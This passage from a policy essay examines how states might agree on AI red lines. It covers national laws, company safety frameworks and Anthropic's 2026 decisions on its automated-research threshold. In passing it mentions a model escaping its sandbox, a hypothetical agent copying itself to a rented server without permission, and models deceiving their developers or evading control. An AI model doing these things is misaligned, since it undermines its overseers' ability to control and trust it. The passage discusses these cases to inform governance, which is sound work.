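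States have also agreed on major treaties without a disaster first. In 1967 they banned placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit, before anyone had done so. They adopted the Montreal Protocol after scientists discovered the ozone hole, when the damage was growing but was not yet a catastrophe for people.

The events of 2026 have been a small test of the theory. A model escaped from its sandbox in July, and by September 20 governments were citing incidents of this kind in a joint appeal. Such incidents can evidently prompt middle powers to speak, but the United States and China did not sign. If Wilkinson and colleagues are right, it will take a worse incident to persuade them.

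The theory that a crisis will lead governments to agree is a problem for campaigners for red lines. Their case rests on irreversible harms, and a crisis of that kind would leave no chance to write better rules afterwards. The theory is useful only if the first crisis is bad enough to change minds in Washington and Beijing but mild enough to recover from, which nobody can arrange.

If such a crisis comes, procedures may again be the first thing states agree on. Five months after Chernobyl, they adopted a convention that requires governments to notify each other of nuclear accidents that could cross borders. The Convention on Nuclear Safety took another eight years. Early notification was easy to accept because governments had just learned about a radioactive cloud from Swedish monitoring stations instead of from the Soviet Union, and because it did not require anyone to close a reactor.

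## What national laws already prohibit and require

Governments can agree on an international minimum standard more easily when they already have similar rules at home, because each has less to change. The most detailed evidence on existing rules outside the United States and China is Schwab and colleagues' August 2026 study of twenty AI middle powers. It found many rules about AI, but very few that bind the companies that train the models.

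### How the study counted rules

The sample consists of the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions: France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in Europe; Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru in the Americas; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East; and Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in Asia and the Pacific. Schwab and colleagues chose them for regional spread, influence and the languages their team could read, so the percentages describe only these twenty jurisdictions.

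Five researchers searched official sources in June and July 2026 and found 101 laws, bills, strategies and pieces of guidance that either defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or responded to a risk specific to it. From these they extracted 382 provisions on four subjects: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and their monitoring, and incident reporting. An AI model proposed most of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

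The researchers also recorded 205 absences. They counted a rule as absent only after a complete search, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction. A recorded absence therefore means that someone looked for a rule and found none. South Africa, for example, had nothing that qualified, having withdrawn its draft AI policy in April 2026. But there are fewer than 100 combinations of jurisdiction and subject, so the researchers must have recorded many absences document by document. The total therefore does not show how many countries lack a rule.

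The study covers what documents require and does not measure what people do. It leaves out military and national security rules, court decisions and nearly all voluntary commitments by companies. It also leaves out general laws that do not deal with AI, and this omission matters a great deal for interpreting the figures on bans.

### Bans on familiar misuse

Of the 127 prohibitions in the study, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions. Nineteen of the 24 capability prohibitions come from the United Arab Emirates, Australia and India, which mostly phrase them as things developers or users "should" avoid.

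Only one of the 127 prohibitions concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. Nearly every government already outlaws biological weapons and hacking, whether or not the criminal uses AI, but the study does not count laws of that kind. There is no rule for the developer whose model provided the help. Negotiators could therefore start from crimes that states already recognise, and would have to agree on how far responsibility extends to the developer.

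National law provides no precedent for where to draw a capability red line, because none of its prohibitions takes effect at a stated capability threshold.

Most of the bans would also be hard to enforce. Fifty-six percent name no way to detect a breach, and most of the others rely on the regulated party to monitor itself. By the study's percentages, only about eight of the 127 identify an outside monitor. Absolute bans do worst, with 27 of 39 naming no detection method. Schwab and colleagues explain that absolute bans tend to appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which depend on complaints and ordinary policing, while conditional bans usually belong to regulatory systems that already have supervisors. This is a problem for campaigners who want absolute red lines, but an absolute ban can be paired with inspectors, as it is in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

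The largest group of binding bans is in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. As adopted, it lists eight practices:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability
- social scoring
- predicting crimes from a person's profile alone
- scraping facial images to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work or school
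- sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as political opinions
- identifying people in public in real time for law enforcement

A company that breaches the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Several of the bans have exceptions. For example, police may use live identification to find a missing person or prevent a terrorist attack, and an employer may infer emotions for medical or safety reasons.

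Article 5 shows that a large group of states can agree on enforceable bans, but it would hardly restrict a frontier developer. A company could train a model of any ability and still comply, as long as it did not sell or use the model for a banned purpose. The surveillance bans also fall outside the six risk areas on which the red lines campaign reported agreement at its workshops, although mass surveillance is among the campaign's examples. The bans with the firmest legal basis are therefore mostly not the ones that people worried about frontier models want.

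### Four rules for one escaped model

Loss of control is the main exception to the neglect of extreme risks. Suppose an AI agent copies itself to a rented server without permission, and nobody gets hurt. The table shows how the four approaches that Schwab and colleagues compare would apply to this case.

| Text | What it asks for | Who has to follow it | Does the copying break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
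| Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates | AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive humans | Nobody, since they are not binding | Probably not, unless the agent deceived someone to rent the server |
| New South Wales AI Assessment Framework | Limits on self-replication, and real-time kill switches | Agencies of the state government | Yes, if the copying exceeded the limit |
| India's AI Governance Guidelines | Human approval for critical autonomous actions | Nobody, since they are a policy document | Only if copying counts as "critical" |
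| EU code of practice | Developers do not proceed in some circumstances | Developers that signed it | It depends on what the developer knew and did |

The New South Wales framework addresses copying most directly, but it applies to government agencies, which do not train frontier models. To write a common rule, negotiators would have to decide whether the violation is the harm, the copying, the missing approval or the developer's decision to continue.

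### Procedures without much force

Rules about testing are more widespread. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation or verification in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions, but only six are in binding law. Four of these require an evaluation, and two of the four apply to the model's developer: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. According to the study's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty, but its detailed findings include the Korean one.

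Ninety of the 136 provisions let organisations do their own testing, and 30 allow or require an independent tester. Most provisions name a type of test without stating what result counts as a failure, and tests of uplift appear only twice. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessments require anyone to send the result to an authority, so the assessments often stay inside the organisation that wrote them. Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute does some of the world's best testing on models that companies choose to submit, but it cannot order a company to change a model.

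Incident reporting requirements are weaker still. The study found 27 operative provisions and recorded 78 absences. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, although EU law covers France and Germany. Nine of the 27 provisions apply to AI providers, the companies that develop or supply the systems. Only three of those nine are binding and in force, and all three are European, so providers elsewhere in the sample have no binding duty to report a serious AI incident.

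Nineteen of the 27 reporting provisions state no consequence for failing to report. This is partly deliberate in India, where the government wants its national incident database to carry no threat of penalties so that people will report honestly. No jurisdiction in the study has a binding duty to report near misses, and none has made any body responsible for combining reports from different developers. If the same fault appeared in five companies' models, each company could report its own case without anyone being required to look for the pattern.

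A rule can put more pressure on companies than its legal form suggests. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's AI guidance risks losing its licence. But in both cases the pressure depends on the power the authority already has over the company, so a Japanese ministry has much less influence over an American developer that sells nothing to it.

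These figures support both sides of the debate. Supporters of process duties can point out that most of these governments already accept the idea of testing, so a treaty would not need to persuade them. Supporters of red lines can answer that governments have been more willing to give bans legal force. Bans make up a third of all the provisions but, by the study's fractions, at least 50 of the 85 binding ones, while evaluation accounts for six. This is largely because most of the bans concern manipulation, children's safety and human rights, where governments could extend existing criminal or online safety rules.

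Schwab and colleagues suggest, as their own judgement, that governments can fix some of the gaps before they agree on what to prohibit, for instance by attaching consequences to the evaluations they already run. This seems right for countries where a developer has an office or a large market. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would require providers to assess and test their systems, but none had passed when the study ended.

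### South Korea's binding duties

South Korea is the only country in the sample to have written its own binding duties for developers of general-purpose AI. Its AI law took effect in January 2026, and an accompanying decree limits the strictest duties to models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, are among the most advanced, and pose a severe enough risk. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but lets the developer argue otherwise. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore normally face extra duties in the EU but not the strictest duties in South Korea.

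The Korean law requires risk management and assessment but does not mention weapons or loss of control, and it creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. Voluntary guidelines recommend that financial companies report AI incidents to their own supervisor. In the summer of 2026, the government was consulting on a further rule for the most powerful models, which may fill part of this gap. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), less than a frontier developer could lose by delaying a release for an hour. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

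### California, New York and Illinois

The study leaves out the two countries where most frontier developers are based. In the United States, most of the legislation has come from the states. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 (Goodwin, 2025). Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties: developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

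SB 53 names the same dangers as the red lines lists. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A risk counts only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. A developer breaks the law by failing to assess the risk as its framework provides or failing to make the required disclosures, not by building or releasing a model that poses such a risk. Brookings describes this as choosing transparency over restrictions on capability.

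SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and it prohibits large developers from violating their own safety frameworks. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The second prohibition turns a company's voluntary promise into a legal duty, but only while the promise stays in its framework. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. On this reading, Anthropic could lawfully drop its pause commitment in February 2026 by publishing the revised framework and explaining the change.

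New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses nearly the same definitions as California's law. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Both laws count loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a model that broke out of its test environment and harmed nobody might not qualify. California has a separate category for models that deceive their developers in ways that increase catastrophic risk, which would cover some near misses.

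Both states keep incident reports out of public records. Under the California text, reproduced by Sidley, developers also submit confidential summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, but officials in other countries would not see the reports either. From 2027, California is due to publish anonymised annual summaries. An international standard could require governments to share the full reports with each other.

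The most restrictive proposals did not become law. SB 1047 and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares six state bills with European and industry rules, adds that later bills did not include SB 1047's requirement for a kill switch. California and New York also removed mandatory outside evaluations from their bills, but Illinois's law, passed in mid-2026, requires them.

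The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, approves of the result because it considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can (*Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The record may also reflect lobbying, since CSIS finds that the bills that became law were those closest to what companies already did. Restrictions could still return. New York's governor has said that the state could require safeguards such as a kill switch (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

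Fines are small relative to the revenue of large developers. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.005% of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for the same company.

### Washington's orders and drafts

US federal law bans some uses of AI. The Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. For frontier models, the federal government has relied on executive action. A December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. CSIS reports that after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House considered reviewing powerful models before release, but the order it issued in June made such reviews voluntary. Five developers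 (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) have agreements with the government's testing centre.

On 12 June the government also used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. This was much harsher than anything in the state laws, even though the administration opposes regulating AI. It shows that existing powers can restrict a model quickly, but it is a poor basis for an international standard because it protected Americans' access and shut out everyone else.

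Members of Congress have drafted broader rules. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which quotes a safety group's objection that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft goes further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and the government the power to block unsafe models, while also overriding state laws. Another federal draft, the GAAIA, would require assessment by an independent third party, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center notes.

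The three state laws have similar requirements, which KPMG (2026) thinks could meanwhile become a national standard in practice, since a developer is likely to follow one set of procedures everywhere. The United States could then join a treaty on safety frameworks and incident reports without requiring its largest companies to do much new. But if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, that overlap between domestic law and the treaty would disappear.

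### China's approval before release

China controls the public release of AI more tightly than the United States does, but mainly to restrict the content AI systems generate. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, prohibit content that incites the overthrow of the state, endangers national security, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this is a licence that a company needs before it can legally open a chatbot to the Chinese public. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

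The testing rules include a numerical pass mark, which Schwab and colleagues found almost nowhere. Under a national standard on generative AI, a model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators rely on it when they assess a service. It measures a model's behaviour instead of its ability. Most of the risks it covers concern political content, discrimination, commercial violations and individual rights.

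Extreme risks are covered mostly in advice. A 2024 technical document, on which the standard builds, urged caution about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and about AI help with malware and with biological or chemical weapons. The non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, which is backed by the government and was revised in September 2025, also discusses loss of control and weapons. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks but sets no specific limit on capabilities. Network operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents, generally within four hours. This rule would cover a model's escape from control only if the escape also counted as a cybersecurity incident.

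The Interim Measures do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. California's law at least requires confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. This difference matters for capability red lines because a developer's most powerful model may be unreleased.

Negotiators from Washington and Beijing would have some domestic practice in common. Developers in both countries have to document or test a model before the public can use it, and both countries have rules for reporting certain incidents to the authorities. China also requires approval before a service can open, a step American states have declined to take. American states define catastrophic harm with numerical thresholds, which China's binding rules do not. If both countries agreed to require testing for weapons, cyberattack and loss-of-control risks before release, China would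 have to add these subjects to its existing assessments, and developers covered by California and New York law would have to send more of their results to the government.

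## Rules that tie a capability limit to a procedure

Neither the American state laws nor China's approval system names a dangerous capability at which a developer has to stop. Many frontier developers have promised to name one themselves. An international minimum standard could build on those promises in three ways:

- A trigger: once a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer must add certain safeguards.
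- A conditional prohibition: the developer may not continue until it has shown that its safeguards work.
- A framework treaty: states first agree on a general duty and on institutions, and add specific limits later.

Suppose a developer finds on 1 March that its model can help novices make a pathogen, and needs until 1 June to build good safeguards. A trigger obliges the developer to start work on the safeguards in March, but may let it sell the model before they are ready. A conditional prohibition keeps the model off the market until June, or longer if the safeguards fail. Under a framework treaty, the developer's obligations depend on whether states have adopted a limit on biological capabilities yet.

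The Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls such rules if-then commitments. Its main example is a model that could help a novice build a chemical or biological weapon. In mid-2024 most such commitments were voluntary promises by companies, and the paper outlines how governments could help make them enforceable. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can accept the same if-then rule, because it requires little of a developer until a model nears the threshold.

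Biologists have worked with a similar idea for longer. The Fink Report, published by the US National Research Council in 2004, listed seven kinds of experiment that should get expert review, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective. Jackson and colleagues consider the resulting framework for dual-use research the most technically mature attempt in the life sciences to govern dangerous capabilities with thresholds. But AI developers may learn what a model can do only after training it, whereas a reviewer can often tell from a proposal that an experiment aims to make a vaccine ineffective.

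### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, from China. The UK government (2024) had added more companies to its list by February 2025.

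*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, reproduced in the AGORA policy database) calls for each company to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". If safeguards cannot keep the risks below those thresholds, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This conditional prohibition is stronger than anything the governments in Seoul promised.

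Each company sets its own thresholds. It should take input from its home government "as appropriate", and the thresholds should align with international agreements that government has joined. If states agreed on a threshold in a treaty, companies based in those states would already have promised to follow it. The company also decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and considers outside evaluators' results where it finds them relevant. It can define a threshold by what a model can do, by the estimated risk or by the safeguards, so two companies' thresholds may be based on different things.

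Under the commitments, a company's approach also "may evolve in the future", as long as it publishes the changes and its reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and its new policy was hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model at all. Anthropic could reply that it had published and explained the change, and nobody has the authority to decide whether the new policy breaks the commitments.

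### The European duty not to proceed

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains a similar duty, overseen by a regulator. Developers that sign the code commit to develop, sell or use a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". If the risks are unacceptable, or look likely to become so soon, the developer must address them before proceeding, for example by adding safeguards or by restricting or withdrawing the model. The duty covers at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

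The developer decides what "acceptable" means. It normally defines measurable tiers of capability for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and allows a safety margin. It then judges its own model against those tiers and sends its safety framework and its reports on each model to the EU's AI Office.

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the AI Act lets a regulator overrule the developer. The European Commission can evaluate a model, ask the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model, and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission does not need to have set a threshold beforehand. This gives it flexibility, but developers and other governments cannot be sure in advance where it would set the limit.

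### Three thresholds for automated research

Developers' thresholds differ even for the same danger. The table compares what three developers say about AI that automates AI research, drawing on Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025.

| Developer | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
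| Anthropic | Models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles and AI is plausibly a major cause | Public risk reports, outside review in some cases, and delay in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI, "critical" level | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
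| Google DeepMind, acceleration level | AI has substantially sped up AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 | Stronger security, and a review of the safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

Because progress compounds, the gap between twice and five times the normal pace is larger than it sounds. In an example Anthropic gives, better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply the effective scale of AI training by 9 each year. Doubling the rate of progress would raise that to 81 (9²), and OpenAI's fivefold pace, sustained for a full year, would raise it to about 59,000 (9⁵). A developer could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold long before it reached OpenAI's critical level. OpenAI also has a lower level, roughly equivalent to giving every researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant, but reaching it requires better security, not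 a halt.

OpenAI therefore has the strictest response but also the highest threshold, so comparing the companies on only one of these would be misleading. Their baselines also differ: OpenAI measures against 2024, and Anthropic against the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI. Campaigners for the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* want to harmonise and strengthen the companies' definitions, which would require negotiators to agree on a speed, a baseline and a response.

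OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic's promises to delay depend on what its rivals are doing. A common international rule would remove much of the reason for these exceptions.

### How Anthropic met its threshold

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024 and split that threshold in two in March 2025. On 10 February 2026, it concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the lower one, but acknowledged that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

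Anthropic also had to revise the new threshold. In April, it clarified that "doubling" referred to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, it excluded cases where AI greatly speeds up research but something else holds overall progress at a steady pace. The company wrote that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A reader of the public version would have learned that Anthropic thought the factor was below 2,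 but not how close it was.

On 5 November, METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Most of the staff involved thought that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as before. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. In Anthropic's example, effective scale would grow 17-fold in a year at the low end of that range and 729-fold at the high end. An estimate this uncertain can't show whether a developer is just above or just below a limit of two.

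Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. Under its policy, a doubling counts whether the company observes it or expects it. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

### What the policy required

Anthropic's policy did not require it to stop. The company has to state in its next risk report whether it has crossed the threshold, whether its safeguards meet the standard it recommends for the whole industry, and why the benefits justify the remaining risks. If the report covers a "highly capable" model and omits important information, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment publicly. Anthropic would ask for those comments within 30 days.

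It is debatable whether the November statement triggered that review. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold, but the company had based its statement on expected progress rather than on what current models had done, so it could argue that no existing model qualified yet. The answer might have made little difference in this case, because Anthropic had already given METR extensive access. But a treaty that copied this wording could let a less open developer postpone its first outside review.

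Anthropic recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry. A developer past this threshold should make a strong argument that not even state-backed attackers could use its models to cause a catastrophe, whether through its products or by stealing the weights. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, and models with dangerous goals. Anthropic will not promise to meet this standard unilaterally.

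Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay could easily fail to apply too. The first requires clear evidence that Anthropic has a lead, which is hard to obtain while OpenAI and Google are close. The second requires strong evidence that its rivals are safe. Anthropic has therefore not promised to delay if rivals are close behind and their safety is in doubt, which is when a race is most dangerous.

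Anthropic's executives make these decisions while running a business. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November for its planned sale of shares, states that a company controlled by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, although directors chosen by an independent trust will form a majority of the board. Commercial interests can influence the decisions either way, because admitting that AI has reached a threshold may bring costly safeguards, while telling investors that AI is speeding up research may make the shares more attractive.

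### What Anthropic did

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Anthropic's policy leaves it free to pause even when neither of its promises to delay applies.

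The delay went further than some readers of Anthropic's earlier statements expected. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the company had supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October filing as showing that the company would not slow down alone and that its core business plan was to have AI improve AI. The delay is evidence that a developer will take a small step on its own, but it is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would accept a long pause, since the company chose the length and can resume when it likes.

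### What a fixed prohibition would have changed

Suppose states had already agreed that no developer may train a stronger model once AI has doubled its pace of progress. A regulator would first have had to decide when that point was reached. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July, 118 days before Anthropic said in November that it had met the threshold. If the ban covered only a doubling that had already been observed, even Anthropic's statement would not have triggered it.

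Anthropic would also have had a strong reason to stay quiet. Its statement depended on its own forecast, and a company can easily make a forecast slightly more cautious. To enforce the prohibition, a regulator would have needed at least the kind of access that Anthropic voluntarily gave METR, and would have had to act on evidence that researchers at both organizations found hard to interpret.

States, rather than the company, would have decided when the prohibition ended. It would also have applied to the fastest developer first. If Anthropic had to stop on reaching double the old pace while a rival continued at 1.8 times that pace, the rival could catch up and perhaps overtake it. This is close to the company's argument against pausing alone, and an international rule that applied the same threshold to everyone would still have this problem. States could solve it by making every frontier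 developer stop once any one of them crossed the threshold, but then a careful company would have to stop because of a rival's progress.

A conditional prohibition would have let Anthropic continue once it had proved its safety case to someone else, though that might still have taken a long time. METR had found Anthropic's August argument about misalignment far from adequate to rule it out confidently, so a regulator that wanted proof could have refused permission even though METR thought the actual risk was low.

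### Which should come first

Campaigners for red lines want states to agree on prohibitions first. They can argue that testers need to know what they are looking for, and that an alarming result achieves little if nobody has decided how to respond. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, most testing rules do not define failure. A date for a ban would also give governments a reason to pay for the tests and inspectors they will need.

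The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* still expects technical bodies to supply much of the content of the red lines. Under its roadmap, states would have turned the Seoul promises into shared risk thresholds, then written those into regulation and public procurement. The UN's scientific panel would have advised on which red lines inspectors could verify. The campaign hoped that the Delhi summit in February 2026 would adopt a first set of red lines, but it adopted none. The campaign also notes that the OPCW has begun to list ways AI could help people misuse chemicals, and thinks this work could become the basis of a red line.

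People who would start with testing and reporting reply that states cannot enforce a limit they do not know how to measure. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It revised its threshold for automated research four times in less than two years, and eventually based its decision on a forecast. If states had copied the first version into a treaty, they would probably still be negotiating the first amendment.

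A third group wants to build the means to slow AI development before anyone decides when to use them. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on tools and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of its own development. They warned that this automation could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

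The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. At least three signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also signed the call for red lines. But *Pacing the Frontier* asks for less, with no threshold, no deadline and no promise by any company to slow down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would also like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

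Barnett and Scher want a worldwide halt, and they recommend first building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional ability to stop dangerous AI development on demand. They argue that this should be uncontroversial even among people who see no need for a halt today, since the same tools would help against terrorism and other threats. This is probably too optimistic. A government that expects to win the AI race may think its rivals will pressure it to use the switch, and monitoring chips has drawbacks even if nobody orders a halt.

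The disagreement about order is therefore smaller than it appears, because registering large training runs, agreeing on test methods, giving evaluators legal access and developing ways to monitor chips would all be useful whichever side prevailed. Jackson and colleagues add that technical questions about modelling risk cannot be cleanly separated from institutional questions, such as who builds and checks the models. The two sides still disagree about when states should promise to stop. The limit may be badly drawn if states promise early, but they may never make the promise if they wait. Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, for example, declined to add stricter duties after Fukushima.

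### Adding limits to a framework treaty

States have often dealt with this problem by agreeing on a framework first. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, they promised to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but did not limit any chemical. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. The same method took longer for climate change. States adopted a framework convention in 1992 and agreed on the Kyoto targets in 1997, but the targets did not take effect until 2005.

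If members of the Montreal Protocol can't reach consensus, they can tighten the controls on a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer members. The change then binds every member. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty could work similarly, with a technical body updating the tests and numbers for dangers already on the list, and governments having to ratify the addition of any new danger. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok nerve agents to its lists in 2019.

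The United States and China would probably not let other states outvote them on a limit that could stop their companies. Negotiators could require both countries to agree to any change, which would make joining safer for each but let either one block a stricter limit indefinitely. Alternatively, each change could take effect automatically unless a frontier developer's home state objects within, say, 90 days. Objections would have to be public, so a government would at least have to defend its objection.

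### Does the combination keep its support?

So far, rules that combine limits with procedures have attracted wide support when developers kept control of the limits. Companies from the United States, China, the Gulf, Europe and South Korea joined the Seoul commitments, which let each company set its own threshold. Ministers at the same summit hoped to have proposals for shared thresholds by the next summit, but none appeared. More than a thousand employees could sign *Pacing the Frontier* because it does not say when to slow down. Even the institution proposed in the Call for Control would only convene states when a model crossed a threshold.

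The EU code is a partial exception, because a regulator can intervene. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the duty not to proceed. That duty evidently did not deter xAI, but it might have if the Commission had defined "acceptable" itself.

If the two kinds of rule are joined, states will therefore still disagree over limits, but later and more narrowly. By the time they argue about a number, they may have shared test results, inspectors who have worked together and some idea of what would be lost in a pause. They will also be arguing about one threshold at a time, rather than whether to have limits at all. For dangers that are still years away, it is reasonable to accept the delay so that more states join. The delay is much harder to defend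 for automated research, since a leading developer has already said that it has met its own threshold.

A treaty could reduce that risk by setting a default that applied until states agreed on a common number. It would bind each developer to the threshold and response in its own framework as it stood when the treaty was signed, and developers would need a regulator's consent to loosen them. They could hardly object that the terms were unworkable, since they wrote them. But the rule would be hardest on the companies that had made the strictest promises, and any company that saw the treaty coming could weaken its framework first. Applying the median threshold to everyone would reduce both problems. For the pace of research, the threshold is roughly twice the normal rate at Anthropic and Google DeepMind and five times at OpenAI, so the median is twice the normal rate. If OpenAI's response applied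 at that level, Anthropic would have had to halt in November.
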